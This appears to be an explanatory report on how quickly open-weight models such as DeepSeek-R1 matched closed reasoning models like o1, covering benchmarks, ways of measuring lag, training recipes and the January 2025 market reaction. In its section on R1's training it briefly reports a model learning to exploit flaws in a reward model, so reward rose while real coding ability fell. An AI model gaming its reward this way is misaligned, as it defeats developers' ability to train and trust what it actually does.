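# How long open-weight models took to match closed reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

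## Reasoning models, open weights and how a lag is counted

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is released as files that anyone can download and run. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent closed "reasoning model", in September 2024. Since then, developers of open-weight models have repeatedly matched closed reasoning models some months after their release. Researchers and government agencies have estimated this lag, but their answers differ, partly because there are several reasonable ways to define it.

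### What a reasoning model is

Developers built the chat models that came before o1 by first training them to predict enormous amounts of text, then adjusting them with example answers and human ratings until they replied helpfully. These models usually started answering straight away. Users could ask them to go step by step, which often helped, but developers had not trained them at length to do so.

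A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 as such a model and compared it with GPT-4o, then the company's flagship chat model. On a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score rose only from 88.0% to 90.8%. Human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks.

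OpenAI gave few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave many more in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes how it trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The team took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model made 16 attempts at each question, using a fixed template that required it to write its working before its answer. A program then checked the final answers by comparing numbers with the known solution or running code against test cases. The model received one reward for a correct result and another for keeping to the format, but none for the quality of its working.

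The next step compares each attempt with the others on the same question. If attempt *i* earned reward r_i, its "advantage" is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0 (ignoring the format reward). The mean is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, with a limit on how far each step can move the model. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each.

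During training, the model's responses grew steadily longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try alternative approaches, although no one had shown it examples of either. Its score on the 2024 edition of the same high-school exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its working mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore added thousands of worked examples in a conversational style, a reward for keeping to one language, and further training on general requests when it made R1, the model it released as a product.

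Longer reasoning uses more computing power on every question, so developers often let users choose how much to use. The research group Epoch AI, for example, lists OpenAI's o3 separately at low, medium and high effort. Repeated attempts raise scores too. The 74% that o1 scored came from one try per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 tries gave 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 gave 93%. Because a score depends on the testing procedure as well as the model, anyone who dates when an open model "reached o1" has to say which of these three scores it matched.

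The version of o1 that scored 74% was not on sale in September 2024. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, which scored 44.6% on the same exam with one try per problem. The lag of open models is measured against the best score so far by any publicly released model, so an announced score does not count until the model that achieved it is released.

### What open weights are, and why they are not open source

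A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that give the strengths of the connections in its network. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, retrain it for a special purpose, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Users of a closed model depend on the developer to keep it available. OpenAI has retired o1-preview from its API, so outside testers can no longer run new benchmarks on it there, whereas a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 will run in ten years as it does now.

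People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, points out that weights alone leave out the training code and a full account of the training data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model or audit how it was made. The Initiative published a definition of open-source AI on 28 October 2024. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), the definition requires the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

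According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, its definition of open-source AI requires developers to share the training data that they may legally share, but lets them instead describe in detail data that they cannot pass on, such as medical records. Popular accounts tend to be unclear about this. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, describes the training data as a key element of the definition. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Elon Musk's Grok did not.

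The best-known open models still fall short of that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the definition asks for. "Open-weight" is therefore the accurate word for nearly every model that has challenged the closed frontier. Epoch AI's list separates open weights that anyone may use freely from those with restrictions and those for non-commercial use only. All of them count as open here, because the lag is measured to the point when the public can get the trained model. Mozilla's ranking has a separate label for models whose developers have announced weights but not yet released them. Those models don't count yet, and their lag is still growing.

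### The tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Comparisons of open and closed reasoning models repeatedly use five kinds.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| AIME and similar mathematics contests | Solve the 15 problems of a hard exam for top US high-school students (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination), or of a contest in the same style; each answer is a single number |
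| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real problems reported in public Python projects, so that the project's tests pass |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a puzzle of coloured grids from a few examples and apply it to a new grid |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-written questions from many academic fields |

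It matters who scores the models, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, includes an audit of this. Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond and a mock AIME itself, 16 times per model in one fixed set-up. The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on ARC-AGI-2 with questions that the public cannot download, though it has to send them to the companies' servers to test closed models. The official board for Humanity's Last Exam uses one set-up for all models, but it had so few Chinese open models that the analysis filled in scores for open models from public and self-reported results.

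Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the results to distinguish them. OpenAI said in 2024 that this had happened with two older mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K. Models that score 97% and 98% on a saturated test may differ in ability by much more than their scores suggest. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, a problem called contamination.

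### Lag and score gap

Suppose that developers release the following closed and open models, each on the first day of the month, and that no earlier open model scored 50 or higher.

| Release date | Closed model scores | Open model scores |
|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | |
| April | 60 | |
| July | 70 | |
| September | | 60 |

The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a level of performance and the first open-weight model reaching it. A closed model first scored 60 in April and an open one in September, so the lag at that level is five months. The score gap is the difference between the best closed and best open models' scores on the same day, which on 1 September is 70 − 60, or ten points. If both records are plotted over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the curves, as *How far do open weights trail the frontier?* defines it, and the score gap is the vertical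 distance.

The score gap or the lag can shrink while the other stays the same. If closed models had gained ten points a month instead of ten a quarter, the same ten-point gap would correspond to a lag of one month instead of three.

Each level also has its own lag. September's open model was the first open model to reach 50 as well as 60, and a closed model had reached 50 in January, so the lag at that level was eight months. *How far behind are open models?* sets thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model crosses each one to when an open model does. If the same two models account for several thresholds on one benchmark, it counts them once. For the invented table, it would record one lag of eight months and one of five.

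A simpler method uses only the level the new open model has just reached. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives this as lag = D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. This is the release-day lag, and for September's model it is five months.

A release-day lag shows open models at their closest, since the lag grows by a day the next day. The running lag is the same measure recalculated every day. Suppose nobody releases another model until 1 December, when a second open model scores 70.

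| Date | Best closed | Best open | Score gap | Months since a closed model first scored as high as the best open one | Months since closed models moved past that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 70 | 60 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 October | 70 | 60 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 November | 70 | 60 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 December | 70 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The running lag, shown in the fifth column, climbs from five months towards eight before the December release resets it to five. Both open models have a release-day lag of five months, but the running lag between their releases averages six and a half. The release-day lag measures how quickly open developers reproduce a given level, while the running lag measures how far behind a user of open models is on an ordinary day.

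The last column measures something slightly different, and some published figures may rest on it. Epoch AI calculates a lag for each day, counting from the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open one. Taken literally, that date in the September row is the last day of June, just before the closed model with 70 points came out, so the lag is two months. Another sentence in Epoch's description could mean that the count starts at the release of the closed model that the open one has caught, which again gives April and a lag of five months. In the December row, where the open model has drawn level, the lag is zero on the first reading and five months on the second.

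### Looking back and looking forward

The backward-looking lag on 1 September is the time since closed models first reached the level of the best open model on that date. It is five months, and it can be calculated entirely from past events.

The forward-looking lag is the time open models will need to match today's best closed model, which has 70 points. On 1 September, this lag is unknown. The closed model has been out for two months and no open model has matched it, so the table shows only that the lag will be longer than two months. The lag becomes known in December, when an open release matches the July model after five months. If no open model ever reached 70 points, the lag would remain unknown.

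Averaging only the waits that have ended makes recent months look better than they turn out to be. Suppose closed models set records on two benchmarks in July, and by September an open model has matched one of them. The average of the finished waits is two months, but the unfinished wait has already lasted that long and can only raise the average when it ends. *How far behind are open models?* avoids this problem by filing each wait under the date of the open model that ended it, and by marking levels that no open model has reached as pending. The drawback is that its figure for any month describes waits that began some time earlier.

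### Composite indices

Single benchmarks saturate, and testers run different models on different benchmarks. A composite index combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model. The simplest method is to average the scores, and the testing company Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average for its Intelligence Index. That index uses today's hard tests, so models from 2023 all score low and their order relative to each other is noisy, as yaroslavvb notes.

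Item response theory offers another way. It comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams, and it estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of results. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty δ with probability

P = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of success, P, is 50%. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, P is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, P is 27%. The odds of success, P / (1 − P), equal e^(θ − δ), so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every question.

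This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose all the questions within a test are equally difficult, and model A scores 50% on test X and 27% on test Y. Then Y is one unit harder than X. If model B took only X, model C took only Y, and both scored 50%, then C is one unit more able than B. With hundreds of results, no set of values will match them all exactly, so a computer looks for the values that fit best.

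The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works similarly, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumed that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now uses the curve above and adds a slope for each benchmark, which sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2.

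Only differences in ability affect the formula, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Scores are therefore not percentages. Epoch AI notes in its *FAQ* that the index has no maximum, and that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a different scale, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A difference of 200 points is half of that on a scale where points add and odds multiply, so the factor is the square root of ten:

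10^(200/400) = √10 ≈ 3.2.

In its evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI rounds this to three times the odds per 200 points. The resulting gain in percentage points depends on where a model starts. A model that solves half of a set of tasks has odds of 1 to 1, and 200 more points would raise its odds to 3.2 to 1, or 76% of tasks solved. A model that starts at 20% would reach 44%, and one that starts at 90% would reach about 97%.

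Converting index scores into a lag in months can magnify small errors. If the scores in the invented table are index values, September's open model has 60 points and a release-day lag of five months. Had it scored 61, the earliest closed model to do at least as well would have been July's, and the lag would have been two months. A one-point difference, well within the uncertainty of any real index, shortens the lag by three months because the best closed score rises in steps as new models are released. Evaluators therefore need a rule for when two scores count as a match, and they have not all chosen the same one.

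## From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1, September 2024 to January 2025

Developers of open-weight models first matched a closed reasoning model in the winter of 2024–25. OpenAI released o1-preview 130 days before DeepSeek released R1, but OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba all released other reasoning models in between. The lag was therefore between 34 and 130 days, depending on which closed and open models are compared.

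### The releases

| Date | Model | Developer | Public weights | Days since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | No | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | No | 69 |
| 27 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Yes | 76 |
| 5 December 2024 | o1, in ChatGPT | OpenAI | No | 84 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1, updated version in the API | OpenAI | No | 96 |
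| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Yes | 130 |

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview to paying ChatGPT users, who could at first send it only 30 messages a week, and to some API customers (OpenAI, 2024). The same day, it published test scores for o1, a stronger model still in development.

On 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview's release, DeepSeek (2024) put a rival, R1-Lite-Preview, on its chat website. It promised "Open-source models & API coming soon!" but gave no date, as The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* pointed out. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, the model scored 52.5% on AIME against 44.6% for o1-preview, but fell behind on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. One participant in a forum discussion, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024), found it level with o1-preview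 on school competition mathematics and worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. DeepSeek eventually published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, but not those of R1-Lite-Preview, so this report counts it as a closed model.

Alibaba's Qwen team was the first of the three to offer a download. Qwen (2024) gives the date of QwQ-32B-Preview only as November. On 27 November, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described it in *QwQ* as brand new, with a 20-gigabyte file and an Apache 2 licence, which permits commercial use. Alibaba published no research paper with it, according to ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024), so other developers got the model without an explanation of how it was made.

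The full o1 can be dated to 5 or 17 December 2024. Its system card, a report on the model's safety tests, is dated 5 December and covers a version labelled "o1-dec5-release" (OpenAI, 2024). On 17 December, OpenAI began offering o1 through the API, in a version it had trained further since releasing o1 to ChatGPT users about two weeks earlier (OpenAI, 2024).

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with a technical report and under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model (DeepSeek, 2025). The company described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1".

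### The scores

That comparison is based on a table in *DeepSeek-R1*, which is also the source of the scores below for o1, R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. The o1-preview scores come from OpenAI's announcements. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the older MATH test. Codeforces is a website for programming contests, and it rates contestants with a system like the one used in chess.

| Benchmark | o1-preview | QwQ-32B-Preview | o1 (17 December version) | R1 |
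|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one try per problem | 44.6% | 50.0% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 85.5% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 54.5% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,258 | – | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.3% | – | 48.9% | 49.2% |

No single tester ran all four models. DeepSeek copied o1's figures from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching the API from mainland China. It ran its own tests of R1, averaging the results of 64 attempts at each AIME and GPQA question.

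A model's score can vary considerably with the test set-up. OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored 44.6% on AIME in September and 42.0% in December. The same model's Codeforces rating was 1,258 in OpenAI's simulated contests, while *Reasoning Revealed* reports a rating of 1,428 in a comparison with R1-Lite-Preview. A commenter in the November forum discussion noticed that OpenAI had reported a MATH score of 76.6% for GPT-4o at its launch but 60.3% in the o1 announcement. Gaps of two or three points on AIME, or 150 on Codeforces, are therefore too small to be meaningful when the scores come from different testers.

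By that standard, R1 and o1 tie on four of the five benchmarks. R1's lead on AIME is about a tenth of one problem on a 15-problem exam, and its lead on SWE-bench Verified is one or two tasks out of 500. o1's lead on GPQA Diamond is larger, at 4.2 points or about eight of the test's 198 questions, and DeepSeek's table marks it as statistically significant.

In mathematics and contest programming, R1 beat o1-preview by too much for differences in testing to explain. It solved five more of the 15 AIME problems, and its Codeforces rating was about 770 points higher. But R1 scored slightly lower than o1-preview on GPQA Diamond. QwQ-32B-Preview beat o1-preview by about five points on each mathematics test but trailed it by almost 19 on GPQA Diamond. Its score there was closer to that of GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, which scored 50.6%.

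SWE-bench Verified is a poor test of whether open models had caught up with closed ones in reasoning. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is closed but was not a reasoning model, has the highest score in DeepSeek's table, 50.8%. DeepSeek-V3, the open chat model released in December, scored 42.0%, slightly above o1-preview.

Outside these five tests, R1 was not quite on par with o1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reported R1 ahead on 5 of 11 measures. R1's biggest lead was 2.5 points, on a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench. o1 led by 8.4 points on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test, and by 17 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. DeepSeek had also used AIME as its main yardstick during development, which may have raised R1's score on it. On the 2025 exam, which came out after R1's training, R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems and o1 solved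 12.0. R1 did tie with o1 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January, the two shared first place with a Google model in a ranking that adjusts for the style of the answers.

### Four ways to count the lag

Among the models above, the waits at each level were as follows.

| Level | Closed model that set it | First open model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
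| AIME 2024, 44.6% | o1-preview, 12 September | QwQ-32B-Preview, 27 November | 76 days |
| GPQA Diamond, 73.3% | o1-preview, 12 September | R1-Zero, 20 January | 130 days |
| AIME 2024, 79.2% | o1, 17 December | R1, 20 January | 34 days |
| GPQA Diamond, 75.7% | o1, 17 December | R1-Zero, 20 January | 34 days |
| SimpleQA, 47.0% | o1, 5 December | None by 20 January | More than 46 days |

R1-Zero appears twice because DeepSeek also published its weights and it scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, higher than R1. Its 0.1-point lead over o1 is effectively a tie, and few people would have chosen it for daily use because its reasoning was hard to read.

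The open model QwQ-32B-Preview reproduced o1-preview's jump in mathematics 76 days after o1-preview's release. The match was limited in scope, as QwQ-32B-Preview's GPQA score shows.

The 130 days passed before people could download a model as good as o1-preview in both science and mathematics. The lag in mathematics alone was shorter, because QwQ-32B-Preview had already reached o1-preview's level and R1 went far beyond it. But it also took 130 days after OpenAI announced scores for the unfinished o1 for an open model to match that model's 74% on AIME.

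Measured from 5 December, when ChatGPT users got the full o1, the lag was 46 days. This is the fairest measure of how long OpenAI's customers had something that users of open models lacked, but it gets shorter the longer a developer holds a model back. If OpenAI had released the September version of o1 immediately, the lag at the 74% level would have been 130 days.

The gap is 34 days when counted from 17 December. This is the matching date for the scores in DeepSeek's table, because they belong to the version of o1 that OpenAI released that day. Epoch AI's *o1* page uses the same date and ranks o1 first among the 86 models that Epoch AI tracked when o1 was released.

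None of these figures includes the time OpenAI had the technique to itself. In the November forum discussion, one commenter used press reports about OpenAI's 2023 board dispute to date the underlying idea to the summer of that year. The commenter concluded that Chinese developers were still half a year to a year behind, which was the usual estimate. R1 arrived about a year and a half after that summer. That gap is a rough guess at best because the starting date is second-hand, but the public record does start late.

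### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 separately, both starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a text-predicting model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek used the finished R1-Zero to produce the first training examples for R1.

DeepSeek calls these examples "cold-start" data. The team gave R1-Zero several thousand questions, collected several attempts at each, and kept those with a correct answer and readable working. Annotators rewrote some of the working in a natural, conversational style, a language model used these rewrites as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. The team then fine-tuned V3-Base, training it further on these example answers. The resulting model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was much worse at mathematics, scoring 59.0% on AIME, almost 19 points lower.

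The next stage was reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, much as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for keeping to one language. This reward was the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the intended language. The AIME score recovered to 74.0%.

DeepSeek then used this improved model to make a much larger set of examples. It sampled many answers to each question and threw away the wrong ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. This left about 600,000 worked solutions. For questions whose answers a simple program could not check, DeepSeek-V3 compared each attempt with a reference answer. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and software repair. Starting again from V3-Base, it fine-tuned the model on the whole collection.

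The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek still used rules to score questions with checkable answers, and in the final 400 steps it added two models to score general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety. When it trained for longer against the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising but performance on Codeforces problems fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring.

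| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (separate model) | 77.9% | 75.8% | 53.6% |
| After fine-tuning on cold-start data | 59.0% | 66.1% | 77.0% |
| After the first reinforcement stage | 74.0% | 70.7% | 73.2% |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 75.6% |
| R1, after the final reinforcement stage | 79.8% | 71.5% | 92.3% |

DeepSeek-R1's additional training stages raised its score almost 40 points above R1-Zero's on ArenaHard, where another language model judges replies to demanding everyday requests, but raised its score on the AIME mathematics test by only two points. A developer who wanted to match o1 in mathematics needed a strong base model and the simpler training used for R1-Zero, while the additional stages made the model suitable for general use.

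### What OpenAI had disclosed

OpenAI's September announcement showed that the approach worked. OpenAI said that o1's results kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think on each question, and it published several complete examples of o1-preview's reasoning. OpenAI added in the December system card that the training data included public, licensed and in-house material.

OpenAI did not disclose how it calculated the rewards for training o1, which algorithm it used, what questions it trained on or how large the model was. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for "competitive advantage". Competitors therefore could not easily collect the full reasoning and train on it.

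Even so, OpenAI's announcement helped them a lot. The commenter who estimated that Chinese developers were six months to a year behind noted that catching up is far easier once somebody has shown that an idea works and published samples of the output. Another participant pointed out that researchers had been publishing papers on this kind of training for a year. DeepSeek could also draw on its own work. Earlier in 2024, members of the R1 team had published the algorithm they later used to train R1-Zero.

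DeepSeek's paper also describes methods that failed. The team tried rewarding each step of the working as well as the final answer. This failed because it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins, or whether a step is right, and because models learn to exploit the scoring. The team also tried the kind of search that the Go program AlphaGo used, in which the computer explores many possible continuations before committing to one. Text offers far more possible continuations than a Go board, and the method did not scale. Reinforcement learning produced no meaningful gains on AIME for models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but it began to work at 32 billion and above.

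There is some doubt about how independent this work was. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add any on purpose. To check whether the method needed such material, DeepSeek applied it to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, dated August 2024, before o1 existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version. So the method can work without o1's output, although this does not show how much V3-Base had learned from OpenAI's models.

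### Why others could repeat it quickly

Unlike QwQ-32B-Preview, R1 came with a report on how it was trained. DeepSeek said it had fully disclosed the training techniques, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. VentureBeat's launch article, *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI*, quoted the report's account of the final training stages. The release was not strictly open source. DeepSeek published code for running R1, but the paper prints "xxx" where the address for the promised training data should be.

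Any developer who already had a strong base model could afford to copy the method. It needs few people, because a program can mark mathematics and code, and human work went mainly into the few thousand cold-start examples. It also costs little compared with building the base model. In a version of the paper revised after April 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, R1 and their fine-tuning data together took 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $294,000 at a rent of $2 an hour. These figures leave out its earlier experiments on smaller models. V3 had taken 2.8 million hours, according to figures quoted in the forum discussion, so the reasoning stages added about 5% to the computing bill. The two main training runs lasted less than two weeks on 512 chips.

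DeepSeek itself tried the recipe on another company's model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Base scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, practically the same as QwQ-32B-Preview. Simple reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards was therefore enough to match the model Alibaba had built by an unpublished method two months before R1.

Alibaba released QwQ-32B, the follow-up to QwQ-32B-Preview, on 5 March 2025, 44 days after R1. The Qwen team said that reinforcement learning had made it comparable to R1 with 32 billion parameters instead of 671 billion (Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*). The team had its own reasoning model before R1 appeared, so the 44 days do not measure how long it takes to copy R1 from scratch.

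## How DeepSeek-R1 was misread as the end of the US lead

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and alarm in the United States peaked a week later. Many investors and commentators took the model as proof that American companies had lost their lead in AI, that a frontier model now cost a few million dollars, and that US limits on chip sales to China had failed.

### The week of 27 January 2025

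DeepSeek's chatbot app, available in the United States since 10 January, overtook ChatGPT on 27 January to become the top free app in Apple's US store, according to Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). R1 alone doesn't explain the app's rise, because Dawn described the app as running on DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model from December.

The same day, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers train on, closed 16.86% lower, leaving the company worth about $2.9 trillion. According to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), no company had ever lost so much market value in one day. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a Fortune newsletter, also reported that the chip designer Broadcom fell more than 19% and that Oracle, which was investing in a $500 billion data-centre project, fell roughly 15%. Investors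 had been counting on AI developers to buy ever more chips, and DeepSeek seemed to have needed few.

President Donald Trump said that day that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American companies, as DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) reported. The investor Marc Andreessen compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that surprised the United States in 1957. Analysts disagreed about the damage to companies that sell closed models. Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights & Strategy told Fortune that they had "momentary advantages" but no lasting ones. Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush expected no major US company to build its AI systems on DeepSeek.

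The heads of the American companies were calmer. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft both called DeepSeek's work impressive, and Nvidia praised it too. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" in his 29 January essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because users could read its reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid its models' reasoning.

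### The tie with o1, and o3

R1 tied with o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, though o1 still led on science questions and factual recall. But OpenAI had already presented results for a better model, o1's successor o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1's release. The company did not say when customers would get o3, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024).

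According to Willison's notes from the presentation, o3 scored 96.7% on AIME 2024 in OpenAI's charts, against 83.3% for o1, and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, against 78.0%. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* lists a Codeforces rating of 2,727 for o3, about 700 points above R1's, and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, 22.8 points above o1. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3 solved 25.2%, where earlier models had solved 2%.

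OpenAI's AIME figures are not comparable with R1's 79.8%, which is an average over single tries. OpenAI's chart put o1-preview at 56.7%, twelve points above its one-try score, and the 83.3% for o1 matches the score OpenAI had earlier got by taking the most common of 64 answers. The 96.7% for o3 probably came from repeated tries as well. Taking the most common answer also raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 77.9% to 86.7%, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. It is harder to attribute the gap of more than 20 points on SWE-bench Verified to scoring methods.

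OpenAI had also spent heavily to get some of these results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzles within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored 5%. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that the released version was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

On 27 January, only OpenAI and its testers could use o3, and R1 had matched the best reasoning model OpenAI sold on some tests. It was a mistake to conclude that DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI itself, and evidence to the contrary had been public for five weeks.

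### What the "$6 million" covered

Nusca's newsletter reported that DeepSeek had developed its new model in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost, and that the model matched or beat o1 on several benchmarks. But the cost figure was for V3, not R1, the model that had achieved those scores. DeepSeek had not yet published any cost for R1.

The V3 figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before R1. DeepSeek counted the hours it used Nvidia H800 chips to train the final version of the model and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It did the same for R1 in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* described this as the company's first estimate of R1's training costs.

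| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: training as a chat model | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: producing the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
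| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The two costs total $5.87 million, so "under $6 million" was roughly right for the final training of both models combined.

DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated about 2.5 million, using standard formulas that relate a model's size to the computing needed to train it. V3 needed little computing for its size because it uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters process any one piece of text. Outsiders can verify the size of a downloaded model but not how much text its developer trained it on, so this check is limited.

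The larger problem is that the figure excludes earlier research and all trial runs on designs, algorithms and data, as DeepSeek said in the V3 report. V3's training as a chat model also used outputs from a model in the R1 series. If training that model took anything like the 101,000 hours R1-Zero took, the 5,000 hours in the table can't include it. DeepSeek also priced the chips as if it had rented them by the hour. Press reports said it had about 50,000 Nvidia chips. Amodei could not confirm that number but valued the chips at around $1 billion. V3's main training run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the reported total. Outside estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

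This kind of accounting makes any developer's spending look low. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on a fully open family of models, puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 an hour. Its developers preferred to report the 56 days, but added that even this reflects a recipe they had already settled on, and that trying substantial new ideas could have taken much longer.

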